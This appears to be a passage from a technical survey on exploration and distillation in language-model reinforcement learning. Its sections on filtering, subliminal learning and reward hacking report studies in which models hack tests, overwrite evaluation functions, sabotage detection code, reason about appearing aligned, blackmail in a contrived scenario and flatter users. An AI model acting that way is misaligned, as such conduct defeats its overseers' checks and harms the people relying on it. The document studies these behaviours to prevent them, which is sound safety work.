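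A program then keeps the explorer's solutions that end with the correct answer, finish within a token limit and contain no repetition loops. From these it takes the shortest solution to each problem, up to 500 per round. Taking only one per problem prevents problems that the explorer solves often from dominating the data. *TREK* (2026), a related method, instead favours correct solutions to which the student already assigns relatively high probability, so imitating them requires a smaller change to the student.

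The student, which receives none of the explorer's parameters, first learns to reproduce the selected solutions token by token in two passes of supervised training. This step is off-policy but uses no importance ratios, since the filter gives each solution a weight of one or zero. The student then trains with DAPO on its own solutions, with a reward for correctness and no novelty bonus. Training on self-generated data also helped the passive agents most in Ostrovski and colleagues' tandem experiment.

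The full method repeats this over several rounds, with several explorers working in parallel. Each round uses new problems, and its student becomes the starting point for the next round's explorers and student. Over four rounds, the bonus weight falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

### Results in mathematics

Punjwani and Goldblum gave each method 300 reinforcement-learning updates, except for one longer DAPO run. Exploration-Distillation used 200 of them to train explorers and 100 to train students. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if at least one of 64 attempts is correct.

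| Training | One try | 64 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| DAPO with the novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| DAPO, four times as many updates | 47.3% | 76.2% |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round and one explorer | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| Exploration-Distillation, several rounds and explorers | 51.8% | 83.0% |

The full method also beat DAPO on two other models. With one try, Qwen3-4B scored 66.5% with the full method and 62.6% with DAPO, and Ministral-3-3B scored 34.8% and 29.6%. Extra rounds raised single-try accuracy more than extra explorers did, and the gains levelled off at about four rounds and three explorers.

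Two rows of the table need caution because they look more like interpolations than measurements. The published results cover three models at seven numbers of tries. In all 21 cases, the score for the longer DAPO run is within 0.01 points of the average of the scores for DAPO and for one round of Exploration-Distillation. The score for DAPO with the bonus is, to the same precision, three quarters of the way from the base model's score to DAPO's. Separate training runs would not produce these patterns by chance.

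The longer run is therefore poor evidence that extra training cannot close the gap. In a separate test with three training seeds, adding the bonus directly also reduced accuracy below DAPO's. The comparison between Exploration-Distillation and ordinary DAPO does not depend on either row.

Punjwani and Goldblum also removed parts of the single-round method and tested the results on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems:

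| Version | Accuracy on AIME24 |
|---|---|
| DAPO | 50.05% |
| Without filtering | 49.79% |
| Without the student's final DAPO stage | 49.84% |
| Complete single round | 52.76% |

Neither shortened version improved on DAPO, which suggests that the method needs both parts. But the evidence is weak, because a gain of 2.7 points on 30 problems amounts to less than one problem. The additional filtering for quality had a small effect. With three explorers, keeping only the shortest valid solution instead of every correct one raised the average over the five benchmarks from 48.95% to 49.47%.

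The choice of novelty measure made little difference. Two alternatives to random network distillation gave 47.4% and 48.1%, still above DAPO. The strength of the bonus mattered more, and students did best at about $\lambda = 0.5$. At $\lambda=2$, the explorer gave an average of 23.6 different final answers per AIME24 problem. At most one of these can be right, so much of the variety consisted of different mistakes, which the filter removes. The student trained on the remaining solutions gave fewer different answers than the base model, 7.9 against 8.9.

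Punjwani and Goldblum checked for damage outside mathematics with five tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction following. The model trained by DAPO with the bonus scored below the base model on these, while the student avoided the loss. Punjwani and Goldblum call the drops modest and speculate that longer training would make them larger. Using a separate student may not explain the whole difference, because the student's DAPO stage was also gentler, with a third as many updates as the DAPO runs and a fifth of their learning rate.

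### Designs that share weights

A separate explorer requires a second copy of the model. Some designs avoid this by sharing weights between the explorer and the deployed model, but then exploration can affect the deployed model more directly.

*Policy Split* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds both policies into one model. A system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text) switches the model into an exploring mode. In this mode, the model receives extra reward for high entropy (spreading probability over more possible tokens) and for differing from the normal mode. The normal mode is rewarded only for correctness. Each mode also learns from the other's solutions.

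On Qwen3-8B, the normal mode averaged 75.2% across mathematics, science and general-knowledge tests, compared with 74.3% for GRPO. The exploring mode averaged 71.5%, but it found a correct answer within eight tries 86.5% of the time, compared with 84.9% for the normal mode.

Exploration spread to the normal mode, whose entropy rose from 0.45 to 0.70 bits per token even though it was never rewarded for entropy. With GRPO, the entropy ended at 0.44. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, raising the exploring mode's entropy weight from 0.03 to 0.10 cut the normal mode's accuracy from 56.8% to 49.2%. This drop is easy to see in a test score, but changes in untested behaviour could spread between modes in the same way.

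The exploring mode also remains in the deployed model. Yao and colleagues' reworded system prompt raised entropy half as much as the original prompt did and lowered accuracy slightly more. A user might therefore switch the mode on without knowing the exact prompt. If a model had learned dangerous behaviour in that mode, blocking one prompt would not remove the behaviour.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *R²PO*, give the explorer a removable part instead. The main model turns its internal state $H$ into a score for each possible next token. A small extra network, the rollout head, adjusts those scores:

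$$\pi_{\text{main}} = \text{softmax}(f(H)), \qquad \pi_{\text{rollout}} = \text{softmax}(f(H)+g(H)).$$

The function $f$ belongs to the main model and $g$ to the head, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. Training alternates between updating the head while the main model stays fixed and then training the main model on solutions sampled with the head attached. The developer deletes the head before deployment.

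The head earns reward for outcomes that are rare within a group. If seven of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has a raw score of 1/7 and the wrong one has a raw score of 1, so the head learns to fail more often on that problem. The main model still learns from the ordinary correctness reward, which makes those failures less likely.

A three-billion-parameter model trained with R²PO scored 45.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 42.2% when trained with GRPO. Its average over five mathematics and coding benchmarks was 53.2%, compared with 51.7% for GRPO. The rarity reward does not seem to explain the improvement, because on a set of simpler mathematics problems, a head trained on the ordinary task reward scored 83.6%, compared with 83.2% for one trained on the rarity reward and 80.7% for GRPO.

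Deleting the head removes its parameters, but the main model keeps what it learned from the head's solutions, including the wrong ones. The published objective also computes importance ratios between the main model and its own earlier version, although the head helped choose the tokens, so as written it doesn't correct for the head's influence on sampling.

Wang and colleagues ran one test of whether a flaw spreads. For ten training steps, they inserted redundant formatting tags into successful solutions. The tags did not affect the reward. Within 100 steps, the error rate rose from 0.125% to 0.875% with GRPO and stayed at zero with R²PO. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one harmless flaw on 100 problems.

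Instruction-conditioned exploration relies on written advice and has no novelty bonus. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) describe it in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*. For each problem, the model writes five solutions under five different instructions, such as to work backwards or look for symmetry, and three without any. Training maximises

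$$J = J_{\text{DAPO}} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^{+}(\cdot|x,I)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $I$ is the instruction and $\pi^{+}$ is the instructed policy restricted to correct solutions. The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight solutions. The second teaches the model to write the correct ones without being told how.

With five seeds, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 24.4% with DAPO to 25.6%, a relative gain of 5.0%. These scores are lower than those above partly because the benchmarks differ and the model had a much shorter output limit. Filtering out incorrect solutions was essential. In a single run that imitated them too, accuracy was 12.9% lower than DAPO's in relative terms.

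On the larger model, Qwen3-4B, the method scored 34.5%, against 36.1% for DAPO. Dilkes and colleagues explain that the instructions gave this model nothing extra to learn. They measured the share of problems each model could solve within 256 tries, a check that a designer can run before any training. The instructions raised this share from 51.2% to 54.4% for the untrained smaller model but lowered it from 63.3% to 55.8% for the larger one.

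People can read the instructions in advance, which makes this exploration easier to inspect than a learned bonus. But the filter applies only to the second term. The first term trains the shared weights directly on everything the model writes under the instructions, so an instruction that encouraged risky shortcuts would train the deployed model to take them whenever they earned reward.

### What the filters let through

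Exploration-Distillation passes only text to the student, so the protection it offers depends on what its filters check. They check the final answer, length and repetition, but not the reasoning that leads to the answer.

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) defines reasoning faithfulness as how far a model's intermediate steps logically support its final answer. Some of the paper's models quickly reached perfect reward with steps that did not justify their answers, and then generalised poorly to new problems. Their outputs were also more diverse than those of the models that generalised well, so diversity alone does not show that an exploring model has found good solutions.

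By the same measure, the novelty bonus usually made the explorers' reasoning less faithful, though only mildly by the last round. Punjwani and Goldblum report that the students did not inherit this drop in faithfulness, but the method does not guarantee that. The filters accept a faulty argument with the right answer, and the student's final training rewards it too. In a deployed model this is also a safety problem, because a supervisor who reads the model's reasoning may approve an action based on stated reasons that had little to do with why the model chose it.

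Choosing the shortest solution could make matters worse on other tasks. Suppose an explorer learning to write code finds the expected test results in a file and copies them into its program. The program passes every test, finishes early and repeats nothing. It is probably also shorter than one that computes the results, so the filter would select it for the student to imitate.

Mathematics problems offer few opportunities for that kind of harm. Exploration-Distillation trained only on mathematics, and its general-ability tests did not measure whether the student would deceive a user, help with a crime or misuse a computer. Neither the reward nor the filters included a measure of safety. The results are therefore evidence about preserving skills while exploring, but they do not show whether a student would be safe after learning from an explorer that had behaved dangerously.

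A designer could add a safety check before choosing the shortest solution, and store the rejected solutions to train a cost critic or a classifier. The check would have to examine everything the explorer did, including files it opened and commands it ran, since the final answer may show none of it. Even a check this thorough would catch only harm visible in the record, and a student can pick up traits from a model whose text looks harmless.

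## Unwanted behaviour that passes through filtered training text

Even if a developer deletes every crash, cheat and dangerous instruction from an exploring model's outputs, a student trained on the remaining text can pick up a trait of the explorer that never appears in that text. The student can also lose safe behaviour it had before.

### Learning a preference from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the first of these effects in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. A program discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a student, which started from the same model as the teacher, on the remaining lists without giving it the instruction. Nature Asia reported when the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026 that such students named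 the teacher's favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% without the teacher's influence.

The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student shared a starting model. A GPT-4.1 teacher did not pass its love of owls to a Qwen student, for example. A short calculation suggests why. Let the student have weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0+\Delta_T$, where $\Delta_T$ is small. On any input, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs, with a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

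$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0 .$$

If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, it never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves towards it, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives differ from the teacher's, so it can move either towards the teacher or away from it.

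The calculation covers a single step and a teacher whose weights have changed, but the owl teacher only received an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect in that case mainly to one steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations. The instruction acts on the teacher much as such a vector would, and training on the numbers builds a similar vector into the student.

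Explorers and students often share a starting model. They do in Exploration-Distillation, whose filters would not detect a signal of this kind.

### The dispute over LoRA

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued in June that the effect depends on a particular training method. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small correction:

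$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA .$$

The rank $r$ limits the number of directions in which the correction can change the matrix, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. With 10,000 lists of numbers, transfer peaked at an intermediate rank, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. Transfer vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. If that held generally, a developer could avoid the problem by not using LoRA.

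Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the peak to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank, and it was much too low for the smallest ranks. When Feng, Springer and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

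Full fine-tuning was safe with less data, but with 500,000 different lists the fully fine-tuned student also acquired the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times had much less effect on high-rank students, so the number of different examples mattered more than the number of training steps. Penalising large weight changes also strengthened transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest that when a student has little freedom to memorise thousands of lists, it fits them more simply by adopting the preference that produced them.

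Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to typical practice. They still refute the claim that the effect needs LoRA. Two other studies also found transfer without LoRA. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that full fine-tuning passed on a weak preference with plain gradient descent, but nothing with AdamW, a standard optimiser. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), fully fine-tuned students of a teacher with a preference for cats generated cats more often than the original model did.

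Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that a trait a student picks up can depend on the system prompt. They trained one student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student named wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% under its usual Qwen prompt. A developer who tests under a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss the trait entirely. Feng and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because they tested their students under the same default prompt they had trained with.

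### Related traits and more dangerous ones

A test for only the teacher's trait can also miss a different trait that the student acquired. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) gave teachers preferences among 30 colours, cities or animals and measured how much the probability of each answer rose in the students. When a teacher preferred emerald, the student's probability of answering "green" could rise more than its probability of answering "emerald". Some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 cases.

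The teacher's trait gained the most in about 25% of cases, compared with about 3% expected by chance, since each student had 29 other answers that could come first. The gains were also concentrated among similar traits. Zhao and Zhong used only rank-8 LoRA and only pairs from the same checkpoint, so their work does not settle the dispute over training methods or show transfer between model families. Their results do mean that studies counting only the teacher's own word can understate the change.

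In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on a tendency to cheat rather than a harmless preference for animals. They steered a teacher to hack a chess environment, for example by overwriting the position on the board, and had it produce 100,000 number lists. Students trained on the lists tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of an unsteered or randomly steered teacher did so in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers alone did not cause the increase.

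At each position in the text, these students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which carry much more information than the token it chose. This made a large difference in another of the experiments, where the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. With the probabilities, 90,000 lists were enough for students to answer in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on others. With the text alone, a student needed 4.5 million lists and peaked at 17.0%. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the student only the explorer's text, though some traits pass easily even then. One student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on 11,000 filtered answers to unrelated questions from a teacher trained to count letters.

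### Filtering a cheating model's answers

Ordinary training text contains more information than a list of numbers, and a filter may leave readable traces of the behaviour it was meant to remove. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini on programming problems that each included one incorrect test. Here, a reward hack is a special case written into the program to pass that test. When the system prompt encouraged hacking, the model hacked 28% of the time.

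Azarbal and colleagues kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and trained the model on them without the system prompt that had encouraged hacking. The model then hacked more often on new problems of the same type than it had before training. Training on the same solutions with the prompt left in place reduced hacking.

One explanation is that the model learned to think about passing tests without being asked to, because it was trained on reasoning about tests with the prompt removed. Half of the honest solutions came with reasoning that mentioned the tests, 32% with a stated intention to pass them, and 20% with a remark that one was wrong.

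Readers of the post raised several objections:

- **The judge may have missed some hacks.** A language model did the first screening. Azarbal replied that the final set had only 146 examples, that a manual search had found and removed two or three missed hacks, and that the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.
- **The filter may have kept only problems that are hard to hack.** The model had written ten solutions to each problem, so an honest one was often available even where hacking was common.
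- **The result is unsurprising.** Developers already train models on answers written under a special prompt so that the models behave as if the prompt were there. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that the direction of the effect was predictable, but had not expected it to outweigh final answers that were honest every time.
- **The reasoning, not the code, carried the effect.** Several readers asked for a version trained on the code alone. Azarbal called this a valuable test, and predicted that selecting answers whose reasoning did not mention tests would cut the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in other models.

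Among other starting models, the filtered solutions also increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. In every model, they led to more hacking than training with the original prompt did. Subliminal learning should mostly fail between different starting models, so readable reasoning probably accounts for much of the effect.

### Deleting examples and rewriting them

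Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, found that filtering failed between model families as well. In one test, the teacher, Gemma 4, nearly always used blackmail in a contrived office scenario where an executive's affair gave it leverage. The student, a Nemotron chat model, did so in 4.7% of runs before training. After Conmy trained it on Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts from a general training set, the rate rose to 25.8%.

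About 4% of the prompts involved role-play, which seemed the most likely source of the blackmail. Deleting these prompts did not lower the blackmail rate, which was then 26.2%. Replacing Gemma's answers to them with answers from a model that rarely blackmails reduced the rate to 8.7%.

Censorship also passed through filtered text. A Llama model trained on a Qwen model's answers denied about 35% of documented facts that the Chinese government disputes or suppresses, up from 1% before training. A classifier had found only 4 sensitive items to remove from the 20,000 in the training data. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers lowered the denial rate to about 5%. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes the same pattern in a version of Gemini, where dropping small sets of prompts did not remove blackmail or confusion about dates, but changing the teacher that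 answered the prompts did.

When a safety check rejects an explorer's output, the developer should consider replacing it with a safe model's answer to the same prompt rather than just deleting it. The replacement shows the student what to do, whereas deletion leaves the student to generalise from everything else the teacher wrote. This works only for behaviour the developer already knows about, and Conmy says the method could become a game of whack-a-mole.

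It is still unclear how these traits transfer between model families. Feng and colleagues cite investigations that found faint but readable traces of the preference in one such data set, which would explain how a student with different weights could learn it. The blackmail result did not appear in a Qwen base model, where the rate stayed at 0–1%.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

An explorer that learns to cheat may also learn other unwanted behaviour. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of a model that learned to reward hack in coding environments taken from the company's own training. They first gave it knowledge of possible hacks through synthetic documents or prompts. Once it had learned to use them, it behaved worse on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. It tried to sabotage code for detecting such behaviour in 12% of attempts,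 and half of its answers to a simple question about its goals included reasoning about how to appear aligned. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversation, but not when it worked as an agent.

Filtering the hacks out of this model's outputs would leave the wider disposition in place. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained only this model, not a separate student, so the study does not show how much of that disposition a student would inherit. The chess experiment shows that a student can inherit at least a tendency to cheat.

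### Using prompts to separate exploration from deployment

The same model, with one set of weights, can follow two policies, exploring under one prompt and serving users under another. What it learns depends on which prompt accompanies the data during training.

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the misbehaviour, and leaves it out in deployment. If the prompt says that special-casing tests is fine, a hacked solution follows instructions, so training is less likely to make the model dishonest in general. In Anthropic's study, a one-line change to the prompt reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still hacked in more than 99% of attempts. The method limits how far the hack generalises but does not teach the model to avoid hacking, so a user who writes a similar prompt may bring the behaviour back, as with the exploring mode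 in *Policy Split*.

In recontextualization, the model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and the developer then trains the model on those answers as if they were responses to a prompt that permits it. This trains the model to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour.

| Method | Prompt while writing | Prompt while training | Expected effect in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
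| Azarbal and colleagues' filtered hacks | Encourages hacking | Neutral | More hacking |
| Inoculation during reinforcement learning | Permits hacking | Permits hacking | Hacking spreads less to other behaviour |
| Inoculation on fixed data | Usually neutral | Requests the misbehaviour | Less of the misbehaviour |
| Recontextualization | Discourages it | Permits it, or neutral | Less of the misbehaviour |

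Recontextualization is off-policy even though the same model writes the answers and learns from them. For a task $x$, the behaviour and target policies are

$$\mu(y|x)=\pi_\theta(y|x,\text{discouraging prompt}),\qquad \pi(y|x)=\pi_\theta(y|x,\text{permissive prompt}).$$

Suppose the model hacks 10% of the time under the first prompt and 70% under the second. The exact importance ratio is then 7 for a hack and 1/3 for an honest answer. Weighting the data by these ratios would raise the effective share of hacks from 10% to 70%, which would defeat the method's purpose. Recontextualization works because it leaves this mismatch at least partly uncorrected.

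Inoculation prompting is on-policy if the model writes its answers and trains on them under the same permissive prompt, and off-policy if the developer adds the prompt to existing answers. Descriptions of the method can easily blur this difference. In a comment on *Steering RL Training*, a post that compares ways of preventing reward hacking, a reader asked whether its version had left out the off-policy part.

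### Results and costs of recontextualization

Azarbal and several of the same colleagues tested the method in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026). The method kept models from learning four kinds of misbehaviour that the training signal mistakenly rewarded: writing to score well on a crude rule, special-casing incorrect tests, overwriting their own evaluation function, and flattering users.

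The prompts used for writing and training had to differ. In the test with crude scoring rules, using the same prompt for both increased the misbehaviour, whether that prompt was neutral, permissive or discouraging. A general invitation to overfit the scoring rule worked better than a description of the exact trick, so a developer may not have to foresee every trick.

The researchers argue that a developer who can name the misbehaviour cannot always correct the reward instead. Human judges, for instance, tend to prefer flattering answers, and there is no obvious way to collect judgements without that bias.

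Recontextualization can do worse than ordinary training when the reward is already good. In one experiment, where a detector that caught 95% of lies supplied the training signal, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%. Recontextualization reduced it only to 6.0% and earned slightly less reward. It can also weaken instruction following, since the model learns from answers that don't follow the prompt. In the flattery experiment, accuracy on a test of precise instructions fell from 60.1% to about 55.5% after recontextualization and to 57.6% after ordinary training.

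With a weaker detector that caught 70% of lies, recontextualization did better than ordinary training. The researchers got similar results when they imposed the same skewed importance ratios on ordinary training, so part of that advantage came from clipping the ratios. They also warn that the effect might fade over long training runs if the model comes to behave the same way under every prompt.

### Telling the model how good its feedback is

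Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, use the prompt to describe the evaluator. Each training example has a label describing how its feedback is flawed. In deployment, the label describes a better evaluator than any the model encountered in training. They published two small experiments.

In the first, a Llama model was trained on politically slanted text with labels such as "strong progressive" or "moderate conservative". Given the label "unbiased" after training, it treated both sides even-handedly in 64.8% of its answers. The figure was 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with randomly shuffled labels. The original model had scored 82.0%, so the labels recovered slightly less than half of the drop caused by the slanted text.

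In the second experiment, a Qwen model judged whether a user's sums were correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and $s$ points for accepting one. The prompt stated $s$, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so flattery earned more points than honesty at $s=1.5$ and fewer at $s=0.5$. When the label was 0, a value that never occurred in training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels.

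The average combines two different outcomes. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to use the label, and in the other three it kept flattering the user. The model also didn't have to generalise far, because the lower half of the training range already rewarded honesty. The experiments support the idea in simple tasks with single answers, but because the method failed in a third of runs, developers would need to test every trained model before release.

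### Whether another model's text erodes safety

Training on another model's outputs can weaken a model's existing safety behaviour. The blackmail rate of Conmy's Nemotron student rose more than fivefold after training on answers to mostly ordinary prompts. Training on text written by a Claude model likewise made Harris and colleagues' Llama model much less even-handed, although that text was slanted on purpose.

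Neither experiment shows that the loss of restraint occurs because the text is off-policy. Both of Conmy's filtered data sets consisted entirely of other models' answers, but one led to blackmail in 26.2% of runs and the other in 8.7%. The difference came from which model answered the role-play prompts. In Dubiński and colleagues' chess test, students of the unsteered teacher hacked no more than the original model, so fine-tuning on a model's own harmless outputs did not by itself weaken restraint.

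Training a model on its own current outputs (on-policy training) avoids importing another model's traits, but it is not reliably safe either, because it still reinforces whatever earns reward. Anthropic's model became misaligned while learning from its own attempts because it was rewarded for hacks. The vision-language model that Phan and colleagues trained on reasoning rewards lost some of its perception in the same way.

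None of these studies measures safety before and after both kinds of training while matching the task, the gain in skill and the amount of data. Until one does, developers have to run that comparison on their own models. A useful version would train one student on the explorer's filtered text and another on its own correct solutions, stop both at the same task score, and compare their refusals, honesty and agentic behaviour with the starting model's.

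### Checks before using an explorer's text

Training two students on the same filtered text, one from the explorer's own starting model and one from a different model family, can help show how the explorer's trait is passed on. Each student needs a control trained on answers from a model without the trait. If the trait rises in both students, the text probably contains readable traces of it, and better filtering or rewritten answers may help. If it rises only in the student that shares the explorer's starting model, subliminal learning is more likely, and reading the text more carefully will probably not help. The second student can be too weak to show the trait at all, as happened when Conmy tried to pass blackmail to a three-billion-parameter Llama model, so a negative result in that student does not rule out readable traces.

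The first student must also use the training settings planned for the deployed model. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, training on the same 25,800 lists produced either almost no preference for cats or an overwhelming one, depending on the rank.

**Tests should cover traits the data do not mention.** The list of traits to test for should start with everything the explorer does that the deployed model must not do, including behaviour from tasks outside the training set. It should also cover related behaviour, because Zhao and Zhong's students often gained a neighbouring trait. Direct questions are not enough. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a story. For a model that will act as an agent, the equivalent of asking for a story is to give it tasks where it could cheat and examine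 what it does.

**Tests should use the same system prompt, conversation format and tools as deployment.** Nief and colleagues' student model, which favoured wolves, would have passed a test under the Qwen prompt but failed one under the ChatGPT prompt. After inoculation prompting, tests should also include the permissive training prompt and reworded versions of it, because users may write something similar.

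## Why off-policy correction fails in language-model training

Even a developer who trains a language model only on its own solutions rarely trains it on-policy, partly because the solutions are often stale, meaning that an earlier version of the model wrote them. Writing solutions can take most of the training time, about 80% in one system that Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) cite in *FP8-RL*, so many developers let some machines keep writing while others update the weights. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) explains that a strict limit on the delay between writing a solution and training on it keeps the data fresh but can leave machines waiting.

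The data can be off-policy even when the weights are identical, because developers generate text with one fast program and calculate updates with another. The programs add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) calls this rollout-training mismatch, and most other papers call it training-inference mismatch. It is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, or experts, because a rounding difference can change which experts process the token.

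Most research on correcting off-policy data in language models deals with stale samples and numerical mismatch. A deliberately different explorer, like the one in Exploration-Distillation, creates a much larger gap than either, and only some of the research results apply to it.

The program that generates text during training is usually also the one that serves users. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* that an update can improve the model when run in the training program but make it worse when run in the generating program. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) also treats the deployed version as the one that matters. Safety tests should therefore run the model in the generating program, with the numerical precision and settings planned for deployment.

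### Token ratios and sequence ratios

The usual correction is importance sampling. Let $q$ be the probability that the generating program recorded for a token when it wrote it, and $\pi$ the probability that the training program gives the same token after the same text. For a prompt $x$ and a response of $T$ tokens, the token-level and sequence-level ratios are

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}{q(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})},\qquad \rho_{\text{seq}}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t .$$

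Small differences per token can compound into a large difference over a whole response. If the training program gives every token 1% more probability, the sequence ratio after 1,000 tokens is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If it gives every token 1% less, the ratio is about 0.00004 and the response counts for almost nothing. If the 1% differences are randomly up or down, they mostly cancel, and the ratio typically stays between 0.7 and 1.4.

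Token ratios avoid this explosion because each token gets only its own weight, here 1.01. But they correct only for the choice of the next token, not for how likely each policy was to produce the text before it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, prove that without correction, the error in the gradient is at most a constant times $T^2$. The quadratic growth comes from differences in the preceding text, which token ratios don't correct.

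GSPO, a variant of GRPO, takes the $T$-th root of the sequence ratio. In the example this gives 1.01, which is manageable but no longer the correct weight for the response.

### What truncation and masking leave out

Two common ways to limit these ratios are truncated importance sampling (TIS), which caps a ratio at $C$, and masked importance sampling (MIS), which discards anything above $C$:

$$w_{\text{TIS}}=\min(\rho,C),\qquad w_{\text{MIS}}=\rho\,\mathbf 1[\rho\le C].$$

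With a limit of $C=2$, TIS reduces a ratio of 5 to 2, and MIS sets it to 0. Both methods therefore give too little weight to text that the training program considers much more likely than the generating program did. When the limit applies to whole responses, even small differences can exceed it, since token ratios of 1.01 multiply to more than 2 after 70 tokens. *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a few extreme tokens can remove an entire response from training this way, and that too much truncation makes progress level off early.

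A fixed cap also treats tokens unevenly. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that when the two programs run the same weights, the token ratio is

$$\rho = p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon},$$

where $p$ is the training program's probability for the token and $e^{\varepsilon}$ is the factor by which the two programs' odds differ. Suppose the odds differ by a factor of 10. The ratio is 9.1 for a token with $p=0.1$ but only 1.09 for one with $p=0.99$. A cap of 2 removes most of the first token's weight and leaves the second alone, although the programs disagree equally about both. The bias therefore collects on tokens about which the model is unsure.

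Their method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), caps the disagreement instead of the ratio, which amounts to

$$w_{\text{CIS}}=\min\big(\rho,\;1+\lambda(1-p)\big).$$

At the default $\lambda=2.3$, the caps for these two tokens are 3.07 and 1.023. CIS leaves small ratios unchanged because ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in one trained model.

### How training collapses

In a typical collapse, reward rises for a while and then drops abruptly. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and refreshed the generating program's weights only every 96 updates. GRPO without off-policy correction peaked at 73–74% accuracy and then fell below 30% in all three runs. Just before the refresh, the KL divergence between the two policies reached 7 to 9 nats per token, which means roughly that the training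 program gave a typical token less than a thousandth of the probability the generating program had given it. With token-level TIS, the runs ended at 76–79% accuracy.

Pan first reached a different conclusion because of errors in the experimental code. The runs without correction were supposed to use PPO's clipping, but the code compared the new probabilities with ones the training program had recalculated instead of the recorded ones, so every ratio was 1 and clipping never took effect. In a second training system, a queue supplied the same first batch for 33 updates, after which every TIS run fell to zero. With a new batch for each update, TIS reached 67–68%. Before these fixes, Pan's own method, SAN, had finished ahead of TIS in both systems. Afterwards, the two were level in one system and SAN led by 7 to 10 points in the other.

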